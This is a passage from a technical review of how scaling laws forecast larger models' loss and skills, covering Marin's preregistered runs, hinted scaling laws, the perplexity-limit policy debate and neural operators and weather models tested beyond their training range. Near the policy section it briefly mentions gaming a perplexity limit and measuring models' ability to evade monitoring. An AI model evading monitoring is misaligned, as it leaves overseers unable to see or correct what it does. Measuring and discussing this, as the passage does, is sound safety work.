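| 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 2.60 | 2.44 | 2.15 | 1.78 |

Assuming a floor of 1.7 instead changes the forecast for 10^23 by less than half a percent. Even a floor of zero, which absurdly assumes that a model could eventually predict text perfectly, changes it by less than 3%. The differences are small because loss falls slowly and the curves have to agree at both measured points. The choice of floor matters much more at 10^26.

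A third small run may do little to show which floor is right. At 10^19 FLOPs, a floor of 1.8 implies a loss of 2.800 and a floor of 1.7 implies 2.795, so ordinary variation between runs could hide the difference.

Small percentage errors in loss are therefore less impressive than they look. Someone who predicted no improvement beyond 10^21 would be wrong by only 10% at 10^23. It is more informative to convert an error into the extra computation needed to lower the loss by the same amount. In this example, with a floor of 1.8, lowering the loss by 0.2% at 10^23 takes about 12% more computation, and lowering it by 1% takes nearly 80% more. A forecast within 0.2% is precise enough for most planning. A forecast within 1% is still good enough to check that a run is broadly on course, but not to tell whether a new training method saved a fifth of the computation.

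### Forecasts made before the result

The best evidence on language models comes from Marin, a project that trains models in public and registers its forecasts before the large runs. Its Delphi suite (2026) contains models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The team used the smaller models to forecast the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast extrapolated by a factor of 300 in compute and was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

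*Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026) describes the method. Delphi depends on a recipe that turns any computation budget into a complete set of design choices. For instance, the rule for the learning rate includes a correction that halves the rate when the number of training tokens rises tenfold. The large model is therefore built by the same recipe as the small ones, and the forecast applies only to models that follow it. The recipe also aims for the best split between model size and data. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than that because it is cheaper to run afterwards, and its loss is higher than the simple curve in C predicts.

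Marin then switched to a mixture-of-experts architecture, which saves computation by using only some of the model's parameters to process each token. Before training a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was slightly lower and within 1% of the forecast (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). A second mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, also finished within 1% of its target (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

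These runs are good evidence that the method still works when the architecture changes, though Delphi's constants probably wouldn't have stayed accurate. Hall estimates that the 129-billion-parameter run is, in theory, 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's recipe. In the worked example, a gain of that size would lower the loss at 10^23 FLOPs by about 3%, many times Delphi's forecast error.

Marin's largest run, with 535 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, finished on 5 November 2026. The team had published a forecast based on runs 300 times smaller, and Hall wrote in September that the run was matching its predictions so far. The run is a less clean test than Delphi because the team planned to keep improving the model during training and to treat the forecast as a lower limit on performance, as Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).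 Dial's chart of the run marks two changes to the data mix and two extensions of the length of text that the model handles at once. A final loss better than the forecast could result from these improvements or from an error in the forecast, so only a worse loss would clearly count against the forecast.

The method also works outside language. When protons collide in an accelerator, they produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists want to know what kind of process produced each one. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained networks to classify jets from simulated collisions. They fitted the same formula to 136 results from small models, none trained with more than 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, and then trained five larger models:

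| Parameters | Computation relative to the largest fitted budget | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 million | 5× | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10× | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19× | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37× | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113× | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

All five forecasts are within 1% of the measured loss. They are still useful, but that figure makes them sound more accurate than they were, because the measured loss fell by only 3.5% from the smallest of these models to the largest. The forecast improvement over that range was 0.0240, which is 13% less than the actual improvement of 0.0276.

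From the second model on, the forecasts drift from slightly too high to slightly too low. This would happen if the floor were higher than the value used in the fit. Uslu and colleagues used a floor of almost zero, although some jets are truly ambiguous. They note that any value up to about 0.2 would have fitted the small models nearly as well. Repeated data could also explain the drift, since the five large models went through the data about 2.8 times and the small ones less than once. Five models are too few to show which explanation is right.

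The constants for jets are very different from those for language, so a new domain can need its own series of smaller training runs even when the same formula applies. For jets, the data exponent β is only about 0.06, so the best model size grows as C^0.21. With 100 times more computation, the best jet classifier would be less than three times larger, while the best language model would be about ten times larger.

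### How much tuning the small models need

Many researchers have found that scaling laws are unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues think the main problem is poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million, varying how many hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size. With 4 configurations, no law was visible, and with 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate law.

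Small models are harder to tune. When Lourie and colleagues drew configurations at random, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Four random draws therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. With so few draws, the loss measured for small models tends to be higher than they can achieve, while the loss for larger models is about right. A curve fitted to these losses is too steep, so its forecast for a large model is too optimistic.

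Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. Gradually lowering the learning rate toward the end of training made the extrapolation much more accurate, but the law was recognisable without it.

Not every ladder needs 256 configurations per size. Delphi's smallest budgets were larger than a few million parameters would usually justify, and its recipe sets the hyperparameters by rule. In both approaches, the small models are about as well tuned as the large one will be. Lourie and colleagues also warn that, even with good tuning, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss itself. They are more confident in using small models for qualitative questions, such as which of two designs works better as models grow.

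### What has to stay the same

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* describes the usual requirement that the models share an architecture and a training distribution, and differ only in size and amount of training data. Even then, a large run's loss can deviate from the predicted curve because training becomes unstable. Hall recalls that Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model, launched with little preparation, had sudden jumps in loss. According to Marin's retrospective, the team tried limiting unusually large updates to the parameters, but this didn't prevent the jumps. The team eventually had to change the architecture in the middle of the run.

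Dial gives several examples of faults that a few small runs could easily miss. One numerical error occurred about once in 10,000 training steps, and only in about one run in ten. The 535-billion-parameter run had roughly 390,000 steps, so the error could have occurred dozens of times. Another fault depended sharply on the learning rate for the embeddings under one version of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. At the normal rate, the largest spike in gradient size was about 6 times the median. At 1.2 times that rate it was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times the rate it was about 700 times the median. A third fault, a sudden rise in loss, appeared only when the team left out a stabilising term and trained a model on far more text than its size called for. A fitted curve doesn't predict any of these faults, so the loss forecast applies only if the run stays stable.

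The standard formula also assumes that every training token is new. When developers run out of text and repeat it, a large model can start to memorise it. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for this overfitting. The term is zero on the first pass through the data, so developers cannot estimate its size from single-pass runs, however many they do. For a fixed set of 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOPs, the paper's law recommends about 7,000 times as many parameters as Hoffmann's rule, spread over several models whose predictions are combined. That figure is a very long extrapolation, and I would treat it as a sign of how much the answer depends on the formula rather than as a training plan.

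The formula is uncertain even with fresh data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative formula, Farseer, that fits their measurements significantly better than Hoffmann's. Ordinary error bars don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when the target lies beyond the fitted range. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive analysis of further training on Delphi models, readers can remove the largest of the small runs and see the forecasts get worse until the fit collapses.

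### What an average loss hides

Even a perfect forecast of average loss may be a poor guide to a particular kind of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. They then fitted a formula to the ratio between the loss on one kind of text and the loss on a reference kind:

ratio = r × C^δ

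Here r sets the initial gap. If δ is negative, the gap narrows as computation grows, and if δ is positive, it widens.

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the gaps between subjects narrowed. For one of the datasets, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and mathematics questions at 10^18 FLOPs, but about 3% higher at 10^20. Loss fell for all regional varieties of English, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian texts, stayed about the same for Singaporean ones and widened for Sri Lankan and Nigerian ones. In one dataset, the models did worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian texts until the order reversed at about 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, so a developer who tested only small models would have wrongly expected larger ones to do worse on Singaporean texts.

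As computation increased, the gaps tended to change more favourably for countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties. This suggests that the amount of relevant training text matters, though a correlation over ten countries can't rule out other causes. The changes were also small, at most 0.9% for each tenfold increase in computation, or a little over 2% across Delphi's 300-fold increase.

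The formula for the ratio has no floor, which limits how far anyone should extend it. If one kind of text is inherently harder to predict than another, the ratio will eventually level off at the ratio of their lowest possible losses, even if it fell steadily in the small models. Held and colleagues add that researchers don't yet understand well how such differences in loss affect a model's usefulness to people who write in those varieties.

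## Predicting a larger model's skills from smaller training runs

A developer who can forecast a model's loss to within 0.2% may still be unable to predict whether it can solve mathematics problems. Loss improves gradually with scale, and even a tiny model's loss helps predict a larger model's. But a test score can stay at zero for most of a series of increasingly large small-scale models and then climb quickly, which leaves the developer with almost nothing to extrapolate from.

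### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model has the same chance of success at each step, and the steps are independent, its score lags far behind its skill:

| Success at each step | Success on the whole problem |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

On a test with 100 such problems, a model that gets 60% of steps right would score zero more than half the time. When it did, its score would look the same as a much weaker model's.

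*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 10% and the wrong answer 5%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, 1.61 instead of 2.30, but it picks the wrong answer.

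Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the score on each question followed training computation in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability as a share of the total given to the listed options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, didn't restore it, so replacing an all-or-nothing score with a gradual one doesn't always make performance predictable. A forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

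These correlations are for single questions. The average over a benchmark can be much smoother, because the ups and downs of individual questions partly cancel.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some researchers have reported "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. As Schaeffer and colleagues recount, later work showed that these jumps can come from the choice of metric or from testing too few questions. In the table above, for example, the right-hand column jumps while the left-hand column improves steadily. Other researchers think that some thresholds are real, and that certain skills become predictable only after the loss falls below a particular level.

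The two sides are partly answering different questions. A smoother metric is good evidence that nothing abrupt happened inside the model. But a customer who needs complete answers cares about the right-hand column, and for that customer the jump is real whatever caused it. Forecasting the skill depends on whether small models show early signs of it. Success at single steps is such a sign only if forecasters know how to convert it into the final score, and the multiple-choice results show that this conversion can go wrong.

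### How often skills follow a simple trend

The main sceptical evidence is a 2025 meta-analysis of existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. A task counted as predictable if its score, after some simple transformation, followed a straight line. This happened only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could also alter the trend completely.

Requiring a straight line can rule out predictable results, since a smooth curve can be predictable without being straight. Also, a line fitted after all the results are in doesn't prove that anyone could have forecast the last of them.

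Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reply with a law that skips loss and goes directly from training computation C to accuracy Q:

−log Q = A/C^α

The constants A and α are different for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 20%, so that −log Q is 1.61 (with natural logarithms), and α is 0.22. Ten times more computation then multiplies 1.61 by 0.6, which raises the score to 38%. The next two tenfold increases bring it to 56% and 71%. Models with 10 and 100 times less computation would score 7% and 1%. Under this law, scores therefore rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as they do on many benchmarks.

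Guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescale scores so that guessing earns zero. If guessing earns 25%, a score of 62.5% becomes 50%. They also assume that a model with unlimited computation would get everything right. That can't be true if some questions are mislabelled, so they also give a version of the law with a lower maximum score.

They ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. To check the law, they fitted it to runs that used at most 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation. The forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average. The smallest error was 0.5 points, on a set of science questions, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

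In the example above, 6.7 times more computation would raise a score from 56% to 68%. A forecast of that 12-point gain would still be useful if it were off by 2 points, but an error of 5.6 points would be almost half the gain.

A second version of the law has separate terms for model size and training data, as the formula for loss does, so it also covers models trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues held out their largest runs and all those with 160 tokens per parameter, and the law's average error on these runs was 1.8 points.

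### Direct and two-stage forecasts

In the older, two-stage approach, developers first forecast the loss on the correct answers from the amount of computation, then use a second curve to convert that loss into accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues compared both approaches on their own models. The direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while the two-stage forecasts were off by 4.4 points with a linear second stage and 4.7 with an S-shaped one.

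They attribute this to compounding errors. Suppose the second curve is steep, and accuracy rises by 2 points whenever loss falls by 0.01. If the loss forecast is off by 0.02, the accuracy forecast will be off by 4 points, even if the second curve is perfect. Fitting the small models closely doesn't prevent this. On ARC-Challenge, a two-stage method fitted the small models better than one of the direct formulas but still extrapolated worse.

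The two-stage approach has an advantage when developers' own small models all score near zero, because they can still fit the second curve to other people's models. Near-zero scores give them no usable data for fitting the direct law. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy.

### Giving small models hints

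Another way to get information from models that score near zero is to make the test easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this with versions of a benchmark that contain the same problems but give different amounts of help, measured by a hint level H. At H = 0, the model gets the original problem and no help.

They tried three kinds of hint. In truncation, the model gets the first part of a worked solution, so H = 0.3 means the first 30%. In masking, it gets the whole solution with some words hidden. In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model that has the solution helps choose each token. Language models compute a number, called a logit, for every possible next token and convert these numbers into probabilities. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

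The researchers test every small model at every hint level and fit one formula to all the results:

accuracy = the larger of F and B + (T − B) × σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃)

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation, and σ is a standard S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that can't do the task, and B and T are the lower and upper limits of the curve. The forecast of a large model's score on the original test uses that model's c, with H set to 0.

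The method relies on hints and computation having similar effects. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, raising H by 0.1 would help as much as doubling the computation, and raising it by 0.5 as much as multiplying the computation by 32. A small model's score with hints would then show how a much larger model would score without them. The measurements roughly support this. In the Delphi ladder, the suite used for the loss forecasts described earlier, models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOPs scored close to zero on GSM8K. When half the words of the solution were visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%.

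Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing and Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs to forecast the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10^23 FLOPs. Their forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast that was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. When the standard law was fitted to only the three smallest models, its forecast was too high. Scores near zero barely constrain the curve, so a little noise can make the forecast too high or too low.

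The hinted forecast is less impressive than Delphi's loss forecast in that it wasn't pre-registered. The largest model already existed, and the researchers chose an S-shaped formula after seeing that such curves fitted the whole ladder. The forecast's accuracy also depended on repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most of the smaller models three times with different random seeds, which determine things like the starting values of the parameters. The average error across nine choices of small models was 3.3 points with all the seeds and 10.2 points with only one seed per budget.

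The simpler hints worked less well here. On Delphi, masking forecasts were substantially too low and truncation forecasts were too high when the target had more than 10 times the computation. The average of the two did well because their errors cancelled, but the errors may not cancel on another benchmark.

### How far the results conflict

| Forecast | Small models' scores without hints | Extra computation | Error in points |
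| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krajewski's law, average of 12 benchmarks | At least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7× | 2.0 |
| Krajewski's law, GSM8K | At least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7× | 5.6 |
| Standard law, Delphi, GSM8K | Mostly near zero | 10× | 12 |
| Standard law, Delphi, GSM8K | Near zero | 1,000× | 13 |
| Hinted law, Delphi, GSM8K | Near zero | 1,000× | Within 3 |

Extrapolation distance explains less of this than one might expect. On Delphi, the standard law was almost as inaccurate at 10 times the computation as at 1,000 times. Krajewski's law had less than half that error on the same benchmark when extrapolating by a factor of 6.7.

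The training data probably explains more. A tenth of the text in Krajewski's main experiments came from a collection of worked mathematics. The average GSM8K error of 5.6 points was 9.7% of the score, which implies that the larger models scored nearly 60%. That is more than twice the score of Delphi's largest model, even though that model used more computation. Many of Krajewski's smaller models could therefore solve some of the problems, and their scores showed a trend.

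Krajewski and colleagues also trained models on C4, a collection of general web text. These models stayed at chance level on code and mathematics, while eight other tasks still followed the scaling law. The researchers conclude that a scaling law for a skill holds only for a particular mixture of data. The meta-analysis similarly found that changes in setup can alter the trend.

The results mostly agree that a developer can forecast the average benchmark score of a somewhat larger model if the recipe stays fixed and the small models already score clearly above chance. Results on twelve popular benchmarks can't establish how often a new task will meet these conditions, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that scores may change less smoothly on tests that combine several skills or have sharp thresholds. The evidence on hinted laws is even thinner, because Delphi was the only model family in the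 hinted-law study that its developers had built as a scaling ladder with one data recipe.

### What later training changes

The Delphi and Krajewski models have only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, largely through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, is graded on each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high grade. RL can greatly improve a model's skills without changing its pretraining loss.

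Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares the pretraining loss of well-known models with their skills. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 paper that popularised scaling laws.) oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of the figures, including scores on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
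| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either model but scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have similar losses, although their scores rise from 130 to 140.

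Loss is still very informative across a wider range of models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula based on the pretrained model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. The release date stands in for everything else that changed, including RL methods, so the formula can't show how much each change contributed.

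Loss is less reliable for predicting small differences between models. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models, which all scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, by their loss on the worked solutions. This ranking matched the true order no better than chance. Part of the difficulty is that the order depends on how success is measured. Ranking the models by whether they ever succeeded in 50 attempts gave almost no agreement with ranking them by average success.

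A developer can try to include later training in the forecast by giving the small models the same later training as the large one. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested something close to this on released families of Qwen and Gemma models, extrapolating from the smaller members to the largest. In one case, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models scored so low on AIME, a mathematics competition, that a standard scaling law predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The true score was 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

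Across all the families and benchmarks in the main comparison, including Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. This gap overstates the advantage of hints over ordinary practice, because the comparison excluded cases where every model already scored above zero, which are where a standard law works best.

These forecasts are about larger models, so a developer can't use them to predict what ten times more RL would do for the same model. That would require a series of RL runs of increasing length. Zero scores also hinder RL, because a model that never solves a problem never earns the reward it needs to learn from. Several research groups have tackled this by starting the model partway through a correct solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect that hints could make the results of RL more predictable too, but they didn't test this in their experiments.

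A new kind of training can also change the rate of progress in ways the earlier trend doesn't predict. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, observes that the capabilities of OpenAI's best models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL may have caused both changes, at different times. Whatever the cause, extending either company's earlier trend would have underestimated its later progress.

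### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. This made the link between loss and skill a policy question. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

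Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

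OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but it doesn't name any tasks or scores, so this prediction of skill from loss would be hard to prove wrong.

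The timing is uncertain as well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A trend over time reflects changes in computation, data and methods, so it is much less stable than a scaling law for a single training recipe.

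Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to evaluations anyone can act on, they don't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on pretraining perplexity but prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They also worry that companies could game the limit. For example, a model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable.

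Another objection was that measuring loss on a sample of code makes recent models look better than they are, because their training focuses more on code. For open models, Ivanov found much the same result when measuring loss on web text or on a mixture of other data.

Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. As oaoage summarises them, loss doesn't reflect the gains from RL, companies can change the number by choosing a different training setup or test format, and a limit would push development toward RL, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic favours a combination of measures that would include overall capability,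 the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Ivanov's figures suggest that if the trend for open models also held for the leading companies, a freeze on loss would cut the pace of progress by roughly half at most. But that trend comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining too. If a limit on loss led them to put that effort into RL instead, as Kaplan expects, progress at a fixed loss could be faster than it was in Ivanov's data.

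## Tests of scientific models at physical scales they were not trained on

When a scientific model is applied to a finer grid or a stronger storm than it was trained on, the physics it has to represent can change, whereas a larger language model still predicts the same kinds of text as a smaller one. On a 3-kilometre grid, for example, a weather network would have to represent individual thunderstorms. Researchers have tested networks under these conditions by running them on unfamiliar grids and by removing the most intense events from their training data.

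### Accepting a grid and being accurate on it

Physicists usually predict a fluid's motion with a solver, a program that solves the governing equations in small steps. Solvers are slow, so researchers train neural operators on examples of a solver's inputs and outputs and use them in its place.

A Fourier neural operator breaks its input into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longest ones by learned weights and adds the waves back together. It does this several times, with simpler operations at each grid point in between. Because the weights are attached to waves rather than grid points, the same network can run on any evenly spaced grid.

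Subedi and Tewari's theorem rules out a guarantee that the network will be accurate on every grid. In *Emulating spatially extended systems using Fourier Neural Operator*, however, Poccianti and Fanelli (2026) call zero-shot super-resolution an "immediate consequence" of this kind of design. The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are in practice.

### How a short wave can pass for a long one

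Many of these errors involve aliasing, in which a grid that is too coarse makes a short wave look like a long one. Suppose bands of rain repeat every 30 kilometres, and a weather service measures rainfall every 25 kilometres. On a scale from −1 (driest) to 1 (wettest), it gets these values:

| Distance in km | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bands 30 km apart | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
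| Bands 150 km apart | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two patterns are identical at every measuring point, so no analysis of these measurements can tell them apart. A grid with r points per kilometre can only represent waves with up to r/2 cycles per kilometre. A wave with a frequency n between r/2 and r appears to have frequency r − n. Here r is 1/25 and n is 1/30, so the wave appears to have a frequency of 1/25 − 1/30 = 1/150, or one cycle every 150 kilometres.

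A network can also produce short waves internally. Squaring a 60-kilometre wave, for instance, creates a 30-kilometre one, and the operations between a neural operator's layers can have similar effects. On the 25-kilometre grid, the next layer receives the 30-kilometre wave as a 150-kilometre one, and training adjusts the weights to that input. On a grid twice as fine, the 30-kilometre wave appears correctly, so the next layer receives an input unlike anything in training. A finer grid can therefore make a network worse even when the weather contains no new detail.

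### New detail and new grids

Moving to a finer grid usually adds points and also short waves that the old grid couldn't represent. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) separated these two changes with a filter that removes all waves shorter than a chosen length. They trained Fourier neural operators on three standard problems: steady flow through porous material, Burgers' equation with a little friction, and a turbulent fluid.

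The first tests kept the waves in the data the same and changed only the grid. In one test, a network trained on porous flow with 16 grid points in each direction was run with up to 128. On the finer grids, the network added short waves that were in neither the training data nor the test data.

The next test kept the grid the same and changed which waves the data contained. Networks trained on long waves made large errors on the short waves in the test data. Networks trained with short waves also made errors, because they kept predicting short waves when the test data had none.

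When both changed together, as they do in normal use, the loss varied across test grids by a factor of about 1 for porous flow, 2 for Burgers' equation and 10 for the turbulent fluid. The errors in the turbulent fluid also grew from one time step to the next. The average error for porous flow stayed roughly the same, but a network trained on the coarsest grid produced visible stripes on the finest one. An average error can miss faults in the fine detail that a finer grid is often meant to capture.

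Three textbook problems can't show how often a neural operator will fail in other applications. However, the wide range of factors fits the theory that accuracy between the training points depends on how smooth the solution is.

### What the repair concedes

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested two fixes that other researchers had proposed for networks trained at a single resolution. The first adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the output violates the governing equation. This made the results worse, and a heavier penalty made them even worse, perhaps because such a loss is harder to minimise. The second restricts the network to a fixed range of wavelengths. This prevents aliasing, but the network then can't predict waves shorter than those in its training data. The restriction works well only if nearly all the energy is in the long waves, as it was for the turbulent fluid.

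Training on several resolutions worked better. Networks trained on data from two of the four grids generally improved on those two but not consistently on the others, while networks trained on all four improved on all four. Most of this data can be coarse, which saves memory and training time. One mixture took up 96% to 98% less memory than a dataset made only of the finest grid, and cut training time by 86% for porous flow, 56% for the turbulent fluid and only 3% for Burgers' equation.

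This result is useful, but it doesn't support the claim that a network trained on a coarse grid can work on finer ones without further data. A weather service that wants forecasts on 3-kilometre cells would need at least some 3-kilometre data to train its network, which would still be unproven on 1-kilometre cells. This fix isn't available when running the solver at the target resolution is infeasible.

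### Storms stronger than any in training

Physical scale also includes intensity. An event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record is sometimes called a gray swan. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* traces the term to work by Lin and Emanuel. AI weather models are trained on only a few decades of weather, so they may well have to forecast such events in use.

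Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans artificially. They prepared five versions of the 1979 to 2015 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. They trained five networks on each version, using FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They then tested the networks on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all in Category 5, the strongest category.

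| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All data with Category 3–5 cyclones (also 25%) | Far too weak |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the western Pacific only | In between, for storms in that ocean |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the North Atlantic only | In between, for storms in that ocean |

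The second row shows that the failure in the third wasn't due to having less data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the first two groups reached a pressure below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. Forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones never went below 980. These networks predicted that the storm would weaken when they were started from one that was already strong. Across all 20 storms, a few of their forecasts reached 970, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

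The usual checks did not reveal this. Networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

Checking whether the pressure was within the range of the training data wouldn't have helped either. The training data still included storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water vapour, so winds and pressure are related differently in the two. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean, which work in the same way, helped much more. Networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean still predicted that every tested storm there would intensify, and many of the predicted storms reached Category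 5.

The study covers one model and one type of weather, largely because each network took about a week to train. Sun and colleagues didn't test other AI weather models, but expect them to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way.

### Record-breaking weather and average forecasts

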